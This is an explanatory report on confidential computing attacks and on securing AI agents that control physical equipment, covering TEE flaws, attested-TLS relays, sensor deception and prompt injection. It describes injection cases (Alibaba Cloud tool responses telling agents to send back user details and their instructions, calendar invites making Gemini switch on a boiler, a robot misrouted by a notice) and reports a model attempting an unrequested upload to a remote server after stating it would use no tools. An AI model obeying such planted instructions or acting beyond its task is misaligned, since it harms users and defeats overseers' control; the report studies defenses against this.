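| Fabricked | 26 November to 15 December 2025 | 2 January 2026 (7003 series) |
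| Code execution in SEV firmware | 10 November to 15 December 2025 | 30 January 2026 (7003 and 8004 series) |
| Skyfall | Microcode 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for November | To follow |
| Mior | SEV firmware 12 August 2026, platform firmware planned for December | To follow |

AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* gives the dates for Fabricked, and AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* gives those for the firmware flaw. AMD refers customers to their server's manufacturer for BIOS updates, so the fix reaches working machines later than these dates. Updating equipment in a field may take longer still if someone has to visit it or stop it first.

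A remote user also needs evidence that a machine has the fix. For Fabricked, AMD therefore published the lowest firmware version that a verifier should accept in an attestation report. The patch does not protect a verifier that accepts older versions, because an attacker can use an unpatched server.

Verifiers also need to check the firmware version that a machine reports. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes an audit of the system in which Meta runs AI features for WhatsApp users on confidential virtual machines. An attacker who had compromised old firmware could have reported a newer version than the machine had, and users' phones would have accepted it. Meta now compares the reported version with one that AMD has signed in the chip's certificate, and the WhatsApp app sets the minimum version.

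### A brief visit to the server

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that uses a small circuit board fitted between a server's processor and a memory module. The parts cost $159 per board in a batch of ten. The attacker needs control of the host and one brief visit to the machine, and can do everything else through software.

DDRop works because current server TEEs encrypt memory but do not record which version of the data is the latest, a check they omit so that they can cover the large amounts of memory in a server. De Meulemeester and colleagues compare the result to a locked notebook with no page numbers or dates. If someone prevents a new entry, the old one remains and the owner can still read it. Under DDRop, the processor treats a write to memory as complete but later reads the old value. A record that the operator has closed a dump site could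 thus revert to "open".

DDRop affects Intel TDX, AMD SEV-SNP and the server version of SGX on machines with DDR5, the current type of server memory. Its effects are worst on TDX, where the researchers went on to break other guarantees:

- They switched a victim's virtual machine into debug mode and read its memory. Each attempt had a 50% chance of success. The victim kept running, and its attestation status did not change. This works only in TDX's default memory-protection mode.
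- They gave a virtual machine of their own the launch measurement of a legitimate program, so that it passed attestation. TDX's stronger mode, which adds cryptographic integrity checks, does not prevent this.

Earlier attacks on the memory bus, the wires between processor and memory, were less versatile than DDRop. The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026) compares it with two attacks that became public in October 2025. TEE.fail could read DDR5 memory traffic but not change it, and it needed second-hand laboratory equipment that slowed the memory down. Battering RAM could change what a processor read but worked only on the older DDR4. According to its developers, DDRop is the first attack of this kind to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

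### Why vendors leave physical attacks out

A vendor's threat model, the list of attackers its product is supposed to withstand, largely determines which flaws the vendor fixes. Mior uses the hypervisor and the BIOS, which AMD tells its customers not to trust, and AMD is fixing the flaw. TEE.fail requires physical access to the machine. AMD confirms in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that the attack exposed encrypted data, but it plans no mitigation because physical attacks are out of scope for SEV-SNP.

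This position is defensible because memory that guarantees freshness is slower and takes more space, and a locked data centre with guards and cameras keeps most people away from the servers. De Meulemeester and colleagues respond that some technicians and contractors still get in, that servers can be tampered with during delivery, and that law enforcement can compel access. The cloud company's guards also offer little reassurance to customers who bought confidential computing because they distrust that company.

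The argument is much weaker for a machine outside a data centre. A valve controller stands unguarded in a field, and a delivery robot works among strangers. The adversary may even be the person in charge of the equipment. Someone who hires an excavator and wants it to exceed its permitted limits has it for weeks and can open it in private.

Someone standing beside a valve can turn it by hand, so breaking its TEE gives them little extra control over that valve. The greater danger is to the people and systems that rely on the device remotely. A compromised controller can send them false moisture readings or a false proof that it ran its function. If several devices share a key, physically breaking into one endangers the others. An attack like DDRop persists after the attacker leaves, so they can choose when to use it.

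DDRop targets servers, and the chips next to sensors and motors are usually much simpler. Moving to these simpler chips doesn't solve the problem, because authentic execution also excludes physical attacks from its threat model. Attackers can exploit some of the chips' weaknesses without physical access, such as the timing leak that Van Dijck and colleagues found in Sancus and the TrustZone flaws on Qualcomm and NXP chips.

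### A genuine enclave on the wrong machine

Attestation can also fail when the chip, the code and the report are all sound, because the report may come from a different machine than the client expects. The weakness lies in attested TLS, an extension of the protocol that protects connections to websites. A website normally proves its identity with a certificate that ties a long-term key to its name. Attested TLS adds evidence from a TEE, so the client also learns what software the server is running.

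Intel's RA-TLS and a proposed standard called TLS-a replace the certificate with attestation evidence. Sardar, Moustafa and Aura (2026), in *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing*, point out that the client no longer verifies which server it has reached, so an attacker can divert the connection to any server that runs the same software in a TEE.

Diversion does not by itself reveal the client's data, because the other server may be secure. The danger, as Sardar (2025) describes, is that a cloud provider diverts the connection to a machine whose attestation key an attacker has already obtained. Any such machine will do, so one compromised TEE anywhere could undermine every connection that relies on evidence alone.

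In a relay attack, the client checks and accepts evidence from the legitimate server, but the encrypted connection ends at the attacker's machine. In *Intra-handshake (aka Early) Attestation Considered Harmful*, Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues (2026) used ProVerif, a program that searches for attacks on cryptographic protocols, to examine seven ways to tie the evidence to the connection during setup. They found that all seven, including the common method of putting the server's public key in the report, fail to prevent relaying.

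That method works as long as the matching private key stays secret. According to Vulners' *CVE-2026-33697*, the attacker has to extract the temporary TLS key the server uses while setting up the connection. This is difficult, though a leak such as Skyfall might make it possible. Sardar, Dubeyko and colleagues also list faulty random number generators, which can make a key predictable without any break-in.

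Several products had the weakness:

| Product or project | What its developers did |
|---|---|
| Cocos AI, versions 0.4.0 to 0.8.2 | Announced the flaw in February 2026 and published an advisory in March; published two more in August, both rated critical |
| Confidential Computing Consortium's attested TLS project | Archived its vulnerable code on 22 July 2026 |
| Edgeless Systems Contrast | Published an advisory on relaying on 29 July 2026; still vulnerable in September, by the researchers' analysis |
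| Privasys libraries | Published advisories in September 2026 and moved to attestation after the connection is set up |
| Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp | Still vulnerable in September 2026, by the researchers' analysis |

Some of the advisories concern simpler mistakes than the formal analysis does. One version of Cocos AI could accept an AMD attestation report even when the field that should link the report to the connection was empty. The abstract of a talk on *Identity Crisis in Confidential Computing* notes that the Trail of Bits audit of Meta's system did not find the relay attack. Code auditors look for different errors than researchers who formally analyze a protocol do.

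The original flaw has a severity score of 7.5 out of 10, compared with 5.9 for Fabricked, and Sardar and colleagues conclude that attested TLS is one of the weakest links in confidential computing. The scores only weakly support that conclusion, because a relay attack generally needs a key obtained through another attack, while Fabricked breaks the TEE on its own. The number of independent developers who made the same error is better evidence.

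### The standards response

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which maintains TLS, has a working group called SEAT for attestation over TLS connections. The proposal containing several of the vulnerable methods went through ten revisions before its authors withdrew it on 23 July 2026. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported that month that the group was making formal verification part of its work.

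Sardar and colleagues want developers to attest after the connection is set up, when the evidence can cover a secret that only the two ends share. They argue that most applications have to repeat attestation later anyway, so attesting earlier only adds complexity. Their document is an individual submission, not an IETF position. In September 2026, IETF's *Secure Evidence and Attestation Transport (seat)* still listed active drafts for both approaches, so the question was open.

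Researchers have proposed other remedies that leave existing software in place. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents TLSLatch, which attests that the server's share of the connection secret originated inside the protected machine and holds back outgoing data until that check succeeds. It requires no changes to applications or certificates. *TEE Anchor* (2026) adds evidence of which organisation a machine belongs to, so a client can refuse a genuine TEE in an attacker's possession.

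Sardar and colleagues conclude that attestation can describe an AI agent's technical state, but that whoever relies on the agent also has to know whose authority it acts under, who is responsible for what it does and whether anyone can still intervene.

### Two valves with the same software

For most cloud computations, it doesn't matter which sound server does the work, because the result is the same and the customer's data is equally safe. *TEE Anchor* therefore treats diverting a connection to another machine as a threat only if someone could physically attack that machine.

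That reasoning fails for an actuator. Suppose the farm has twelve identical valve controllers, all running the same approved code, and the north field floods. The agent's policy engine approves closing the north valve, but the host directs the connection to the south field's controller. That controller is genuine and has the right measurement, and the command is authentic and new, so the south valve closes. Its controller correctly reports "closed" while the north field stays flooded.

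This diversion required neither a stolen key nor a broken TEE, which makes it easier to use against a valve than against a secret. Inputs have the same weakness, since a moisture reading from an uncompromised controller on a dry shelf would pass every check on the controller's code.

The remedy is to identify the individual device as well as its software. The Sancus and TrustZone versions of authentic execution do this as a by-product, because their module keys depend on the device's own key. An owner who sets up a connection to the north controller therefore can't end up connected to the south one. Server attestation reports can include an identifier for the chip, but members of the IETF group asked how a client would know which identifiers are legitimate. *TEE Anchor*'s evidence would rule out a stranger's machine, but not another of the farm's twelve controllers, because they all belong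 to the same organisation.

Verifying a chip's identity doesn't establish where it is. Someone could carry the north controller to the south field or swap the wires to the two valves without changing the controller's keys or measurement, so the owner still has to trust whoever installed the equipment. A server in the wrong location may break a contract or a data-protection law, whereas a valve in the wrong location changes what the command does.

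### Assumptions beside the findings

| Assumption | Where designs rely on it | Finding that violates it |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypting events hides what the system is doing | Any event-driven controller that wants to keep its state secret; authentic execution promises this only for contents | The times of messages can reveal a flood or a closing tap |
| Only the enclave knows its keys | Connection keys, signed logs, attested TLS | Skyfall and PowerHooK on AMD servers |
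| Rejecting a forged message reveals nothing useful | Authentic execution on Sancus | The tag-timing attack of Van Dijck and colleagues |
| The program keeps running as the machine measured it | Omega's policy engine and any other design that relies on a launch measurement | StackWarp, Fabricked and Mior on AMD SEV-SNP |
| A correctly signed report describes the software that is running | Omega, and designs that release keys after attestation | Fabricked and Mior on AMD SEV-SNP; DDRop on Intel TDX |
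| Protected memory holds the latest value | Records of used leases, call limits and revocations, if kept in a confidential virtual machine | Staleus through software; DDRop through physical access |
| Nobody tampers with the hardware | AMD SEV-SNP, SGXIO, authentic execution | TEE.fail, Battering RAM and DDRop |
| The connection ends at the machine that supplied the evidence | Attested TLS in Cocos AI, Contrast, Privasys and Meta's Private Processing | Relay attacks |
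| Any genuine enclave with the right code will do | Intel's RA-TLS and the TLS-a proposal | Diversion, which needs no broken TEE if the target is an actuator |

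## Wrong actions from an intact enclave

Suppose the farm's keys are secret, its attestation reports are true, and every command reaches the right valve. A neighbour who wants the tap closed can still pour water around both moisture sensors and keep the soil there wet until the flood detector reacts. The sensors correctly report saturated soil, the modules follow their source code, and the tap closes while the rest of the field is dry. This satisfies authentic execution, because real physical inputs and the source code explain the output.

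When an AI agent manages the water, the model may also draw the wrong conclusion from a correct reading, or the policy may allow an action that its author would have refused. Checks on signatures and measurements miss both mistakes because nobody has forged or altered anything.

### Deceived cameras

Some drones use a camera to follow a person at a set distance. In *FlyTrap*, Xie, Fakih and colleagues (2025) showed that someone carrying a specially printed umbrella can make such a drone misjudge the distance and fly dangerously close. The attacker only has to be in the camera's view and needs no access to the drone.

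The researchers tested three commercial drones in ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started 12 metres away and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, in six flights, but never came close enough to crash. The much lighter DJI Neo and HoverAir X1 follow a person at about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre, which the researchers counted as a crash, in six flights, and the X1 did so in eight. Only one of the printed patterns worked on these drones. The researchers reported the flaw to both manufacturers before they published.

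Each camera was genuine, and its images were current and unaltered. With an encrypted path from the camera to the processor, the tracking software would have received the same images and produced the same wrong result. The cameras also met Scopelliti and colleagues' requirement that an input driver report only what physically happened.

Software can look for signs of deception, such as a tracked object that changes in an implausible way. Xie and colleagues tested such a detector with four tracking models. On average, it raised an alarm in 3.7% of normal cases, in 66.3% of cases when the tracked person carried an ordinary umbrella, and in 52.4% when the umbrella had a pattern designed to evade the detector. A drone that relied on this detector would have reacted more often to the harmless umbrella than to the attack.

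Comparing readings from two kinds of sensor helps if the attacker can deceive only one. But *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) studies coordinated attacks on a vehicle's camera and its LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Agreement between the two sensors is therefore good evidence, but not proof, that an object is there.

### Authentic messages that carry instructions

An agent also reads messages, web pages and replies from its tools. In a prompt injection, one of these texts contains instructions that redirect the model. Authentication can establish who sent the text, but the sender may have no right to instruct the agent.

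*Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that when a developer's AI agent made ordinary queries through Alibaba Cloud's official command-line tool for managing cloud services, the responses contained instructions addressed to the agent. The instructions were to send back the user's login name and network address, along with the agent's own task, instructions and list of tools. The text labelled these details a "client attestation payload", though they had nothing to do with attesting a TEE.

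The developer repeated the requests with a separate program that checked the server's certificate, and confirmed that it was valid. Alibaba Cloud then acknowledged that it had sent the instructions. It described them as a countermeasure against suspected automated abuse and said it would stop returning such countermeasures as prompts. No agent is known to have complied.

The certificate correctly identified the server, as it was meant to. But the developer had asked that server for data and had not given it any authority over the agent.

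Bhattarai and Vu (2026), in *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries*, explain why a model cannot reliably make this distinction. A language model receives its owner's instructions and everything else it reads as one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text). The markers that separate instructions from other material are also tokens, so an attacker can imitate them. From this, they argue for a theorem that, for any system that distinguishes commands from data only by their content, some text has a nonzero chance of making it treat data as a command.

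That rules out a guarantee from training alone, and measurements suggest that the remaining risk is not tiny. In a public competition, 464 participants made 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 leading models, and 8,648 attempts succeeded (He and Zharmagambetov, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, 2026). The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, even a 0.5% rate would give an attacker a 63% chance of at least one success in 200 tries.

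Zorz (2026) reports in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may contain the same one many times.

Hijacked agents can also operate physical equipment. Nassi, Cohen and Yair (2025), in *Invitation Is All You Need!*, used ordinary emails and calendar invitations to redirect Google's Gemini assistants when a user asked about recent messages or upcoming meetings. In tests on the researchers' own accounts, the assistants opened windows and switched on a boiler. The invitations were real, and the commands to the home equipment came from the user's own assistant.

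### The same weights and two different actions

Attestation can also cover the model by measuring its weights, the numbers that training produced. As with ordinary code, the measurement identifies which model ran but does not show that its decisions are sound, even if the weights are public and anyone can test them.

In October 2026 the Canadian AI company Cohere described a test of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, an open-weight model from Alibaba. According to *Cohere says Alibaba's Qwen model tried to send a file to Beijing* (2026), the task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. The model instead tried to upload a test string to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools. Cohere's test environment blocked the upload. When Cohere ran the same prompt again, the model wrote a correct rule.

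AsiaOne's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* (2026) notes that Cohere competes with Alibaba, which was not immediately available for comment. Whatever caused the model's behavior, the attestation measurements of both runs would match, because both used the same weights and prompt. A report that also covered the output, as Omega's does, would show that the runs ended differently but not which one went wrong.

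Testing beforehand would probably have missed the problem as well. Cohere saw the behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls, so a thousand trial runs would have had at most about a 1% chance of revealing it. It could occur up to 100 times a week in a service that handles ten million agent turns weekly.

The claim that a program "explains" an output is weaker when the program is a neural network. The flood detector's source code closes the tap only after two flood reports, so an owner who finds the tap closed can infer that two reports arrived. A neural network's code is mostly multiplication and addition, and its behaviour depends on many weights that nobody can read as rules. With the inputs, the weights and a record of any random choices, the owner could in principle run the network again and confirm that it produced the command. But a flood warning, a planted instruction, an irrelevant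 remark or many other inputs could lead the same network to close the tap, so the owner can infer almost nothing about the state of the field from the command alone.

The guarantee still holds in this case, but the owner can infer much less from it. A fixed rule applied after the model restores some of that ability. If the policy engine lets the tap open only at night, an open tap shows that the engine's clock indicated night, whatever led the model to propose the action. The owner can make the same kind of inference about anything the rule covers.

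### A safe delivery to the wrong room

Robots often have a safety check that refuses movements likely to cause a collision or exceed a speed limit. A movement can pass this check even if nobody requested it. Chepuri and Srivastava describe a hospital robot taking medicine to Nurse Station 101. On the way, its camera reads a notice that the station has closed and that packages should go to Station 103. The language model that plans the route changes the destination. The new route is safe, so it passes the check, and the robot takes the medicine to the wrong place.

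Their system, AuthGuard-R, uses two independent gates. In a state $s$ and at a time $t$, the robot carries out an action $a$ only if both accept it:

$$\text{Execute}(s, a, t) = G_A(s, a, t) \wedge G_S(s, a)$$

$G_S$ is the safety gate. $G_A$, the authorisation gate, compares the action with a mission the operator has signed. The mission names the robot, lists the permitted actions, objects, places and limits, and sets any conditions and an expiry time. Each value in a proposed action also has a label recording its origin, so text from the camera cannot replace the signed destination. If Station 101 really has closed, the operator has to sign a new mission.

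Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions that were physically safe, and seven legitimate ones. The safety gate alone let all 11 unauthorised actions through, because the researchers had chosen them to satisfy its rules. Using both gates blocked all 11 and still allowed the seven legitimate actions.

They then gave two language models a signed mission and a planted instruction to depart from it. Some instructions followed fixed templates, and a second copy of the model rewrote the others after seeing each response.

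| Planning model | Planted instruction | Plans that broke the mission | Blocked by AuthGuard-R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Rewritten | 12 of 60 | 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Rewritten | 36 of 60 | 36 |

The models followed the planted instruction in 109 of 240 trials, and the authorisation gate rejected all 109 plans. As the last two columns show, the models differed greatly in how easily they were misled, but the gate's decisions did not depend on which model the robot used.

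The perfect score is weaker evidence than it looks. The trials repeated six kinds of attack ten times each, so the 109 plans covered far fewer than 109 distinct challenges. Seven legitimate actions are too few to show how often the gate would obstruct normal work. The tests also used only symbolic actions, with no robot or simulator, and Chepuri and Srivastava describe the results as preliminary.

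### What the gates have to trust

The planning model is outside AuthGuard-R's trusted computing base, but a good deal remains inside:

- the software that turns the operator's request into a structured mission, and the software that turns the model's plan into standard actions
- the signing keys, the clock and the register of used and revoked missions
- both gates and the emergency controller
- the software that estimates where the robot is and what state it is in.

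A TEE could protect much of this from the host, but it could not ensure that the position estimate is correct. If the robot is in Room 103 and its software reports Room 101, the authorisation gate will correctly enforce the rules for Room 101. The register, like the excavator gateway's record of used leases, must also be protected against replacement with an old copy.

Even the mission may be wrong. In an early test, a plan sent the robot back to its base. The researchers had meant to allow this only when the battery was low, but had left that condition out of the mission, so the gate correctly applied the policy it had and accepted the plan. Once they added the condition, the gate rejected the same action.

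The researchers noticed the omission because they were looking for unauthorised actions and knew what they had intended. An owner might discover a similar gap only after a robot had used it.

### What a deterministic command gate guarantees

Bhattarai and Vu make a general case for putting fixed, non-AI code between a model and its tools. Their command gate begins with a finite list of action types, such as "send email" or "read document", and defines what parameters each may have. A function then gives one of two answers for every proposal:

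$$\sigma : \text{action type} \times \text{parameters} \times \text{context} \to \{\text{allow}, \text{deny}\}$$

The context includes the user's identity and labels that record how confidential or trustworthy each piece of information is. As in Omega, the model never makes the tool call itself, and if the answer is "allow", trusted code makes the call.

Suppose a document contains hidden text instructing the agent to email a secret key to an attacker. The model may propose the email, but the key carries a "confidential" label, so the gate blocks the email unless an approved step has removed the label. The design also separates the component that reads untrusted documents from the one that can use powerful tools.

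Under the authorisation theorem behind the design, if $\sigma$ is correctly implemented without a language model and every action must pass through it, nothing the model writes can cause an action that is not on the list or that $\sigma$ denies.

This conclusion follows almost directly from its assumptions, but it identifies what developers have to get right. They can verify a small program and make sure that nothing can bypass it, rather than try to prove that a model will resist every possible text. Hardware that gives a driver module sole control of a device helps prevent such bypasses.

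Bhattarai and Vu state that the gate guarantees authorisation, not good behaviour. A user who is allowed to send email can send a harmful one, and the gate will let it through.

### An allowed action at the wrong time

The farm's policy shows how easily this can happen. It lets the agent close the tap at any time but open it only at night, which seems cautious to someone worried about floods. During a drought, a planted message could persuade the agent to close the tap every evening just after it opens. The crops would die even though the action is on the list and $\sigma$ allows it.

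The owner could add a rule that the tap must stay open for a minimum time when the soil is dry. But the policy engine would then depend on the moisture sensors, and the neighbour could keep the rule from applying by wetting the soil around them again. Any rule that depends on circumstances can fail if its information about them is wrong.

Separate actions can also cause harm together. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) lists this among the ways agents differ from ordinary chatbots. The farm's agent might have permission to switch off low-moisture alerts during maintenance and to close the tap. Either action alone could be harmless, but after both, the field could dry out without the owner knowing. A policy that judges each call separately would allow both.

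The steps of an attack may be weeks apart. Chu describes how a malicious document can enter an agent's long-term memory and influence an unrelated task much later. The survey covers 116 papers, and none of the benchmarks in it tests attacks that build up across sessions. Good results on existing benchmarks are therefore weak evidence that a policy would stop such an attack.

### Limiting what a misled model can do

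A gate can limit the consequences of a bad decision without recognising that it is bad. Suppose a tap delivers 50 litres a minute, and the policy engine lets it run for at most 20 minutes a night and then closes it. No message, however persuasive, can make the agent pour more than 1,000 litres on the field in one night. The owner can calculate this maximum from the flow rate and the time limit without knowing anything about the model.

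That is an advantage over relying on the model's judgement. The attack rates for the 13 models in the competition were averages over known attempts, and a better attack could raise them. A limit enforced outside the model stays the same when someone finds a better attack or replaces the model. Such a limit would also have contained the unexplained upload in Cohere's test, as the blocked network connection did.

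The limit has to cover the right harm, though. A cap on watering doesn't protect a crop that gets no water, and the 1,000 litres could still be too much for a flooded field. Narrow policies work best where someone can list the possible damage in advance and quantify it, which is easier for a valve than for an assistant that writes letters.

### Rules too coarse for open-ended work

Bhattarai and Vu defend a finite list of actions against critics who call it too restrictive. They argue that every useful system restricts its agent somehow, and that stating the restrictions is better than hoping the model will infer them. They add that the list can grow to include any legitimate use, as long as it leaves out unlimited, free-form execution.

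That exception may exclude much of a programming agent's work. A "run this code" action can have almost any effect, so allowing it removes most of the protection, while forbidding it makes the agent far less useful. A developer can confine the code to an isolated environment, but the gate then controls only what leaves that environment.

Coarse rules also block legitimate actions. One of Bhattarai and Vu's example rules requires the user's confirmation before the agent reads confidential material if its latest input came from an untrusted source. An assistant that answers email from strangers would need confirmation constantly. The researchers suggest that a gate should wrongly block fewer than 5% of legitimate actions and reduce task success by less than 10%, but they report no measurements against these targets. The objection they take most seriously is that writing a good policy may be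 intractable. They propose starting with conservative rules and accepting that some legitimate actions will fail.

AuthGuard-R rejects ordinary actions if its clock or register fails. Chepuri and Srivastava suggest approving a few emergency actions in advance, such as stopping or returning to a safe place, just as D'Agati and colleagues exempt stop commands from their checks. An attacker could try to trigger those actions with false warnings to keep the robot from working. Chepuri and Srivastava propose allowing emergency actions only under narrow conditions, but checking those conditions again depends on accurate information about the robot's surroundings.

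### Approval based on false information

When fixed rules are too coarse, designers often ask a person to decide. After Nassi and colleagues reported their findings, Google added more confirmations for sensitive actions, stricter handling of links, and software that detects injected instructions. The researchers had rated most of the risks high or critical, and they estimated that mitigations could reduce all the risks to between very low and medium.

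A confirmation helps stop an action the user plainly doesn't want, such as opening a window in an empty flat. It helps less if the attack has also misled the user. Suppose the agent reads a false flood warning and asks the farm's owner for permission to close the tap. The screen shows the command accurately and the owner's approval is genuine, but the owner approves because of the false warning.

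The agent often supplies both the request and the reasons for it. In the competition that He and Zharmagambetov describe, participants tried to make agents act harmfully with no sign of it in the agents' final reply, which is usually all the user sees. Bhattarai and Vu point to a similar problem that can arise without an attacker. An agent may summarize a guess from one document as fact and then base a recommendation on it, so the person who approves the recommendation never learns how uncertain the guess was.

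AuthGuard-R asks the operator to confirm the structured mission before signing, and its designers want the display to highlight permissions that affect privacy or safety. But a language model may have drafted the mission, so a misled model could give the operator a wrong destination to sign. Showing the operator the labels that record where each value came from could help. An operator who saw that the new destination came from a printed notice might call the nurses' station before signing.

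For dangerous actions, AuthGuard-R can require several supervisors to approve. Chepuri and Srivastava prove that an attacker who has stolen fewer approval keys than required cannot forge the signature. The proof does not cover supervisors who sign because they have all read the same false summary.
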